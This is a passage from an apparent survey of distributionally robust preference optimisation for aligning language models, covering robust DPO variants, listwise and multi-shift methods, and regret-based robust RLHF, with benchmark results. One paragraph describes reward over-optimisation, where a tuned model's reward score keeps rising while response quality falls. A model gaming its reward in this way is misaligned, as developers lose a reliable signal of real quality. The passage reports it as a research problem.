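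Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, allow for changes in the whole distribution of prompts, responses and preferences. Their Wasserstein version of direct preference optimisation (DPO) adds a gradient penalty to the loss, and their Kullback-Leibler version gives more weight to comparisons with a high loss. In one experiment, they tuned a small model on preferences that mostly rewarded fear in a text, then tested it on preferences that increasingly rewarded anger. Plain DPO did best when the test preferences were close to those in training, but both robust versions did better once the preferences had changed.

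They also tuned larger models on scores from a reward model and tested them on general benchmarks. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the Kullback-Leibler version raised the instruction-following score from 0.62 to between 0.72 and 0.75, and the mathematics score from 0.03 to between 0.22 and 0.24. The multistep reasoning score fell from 0.44 to between 0.34 and 0.36.

These results support using robust training to prepare for changes in preferences, but the theory in the same paper gives no reason to use it when data are scarce. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error of their robust parameters shrinks at least as fast as $N^{-1/4}$, while their bound for plain DPO shrinks faster, like $N^{-1/2}$. They leave open whether a better proof could close the gap.

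Other recent methods differ in what they let the opponent change. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu and Qian, 2026) uses total variation to allow for errors in a ranking of several responses. Wu and Qian report that this largely preserved performance with clean labels and improved it with noisy ones. *TPO* (2026) allows for simultaneous changes in preferences, prompts and the mix of groups. Since words cannot be moved by small distances, it moves the vector that represents a prompt in the model, as in adversarial training. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that such distances may not match human judgements of similarity.

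Protecting against the worst case can also make tuning worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on comparisons, then tune the language model to score highly on it. Eventually the score keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls, which is another instance of the optimizer's curse. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares two objectives over a Wasserstein set around the learned rewards. Standard robust optimisation maximises the lowest expected reward. The proposed alternative minimises the largest regret, which is the shortfall from the best model for the same rewards.

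Here the tuning itself changes the distribution, because it leads the model to give responses unlike those on which the developers trained the reward model. Suppose two responses score 2 and 1, and an opponent may change the scores by 2 points in total. To maximise the lowest expected reward, the model must give each response half the time, ignoring which scored higher. To minimise the largest regret, it gives the better one 75 per cent of the time. In the experiment, the highest reward on a separate reward model was 1.43 for the regret version and 0.79 for standard robust optimisation. Two ordinary methods, GRPO and PPO, reached 1.27 and 1.20.
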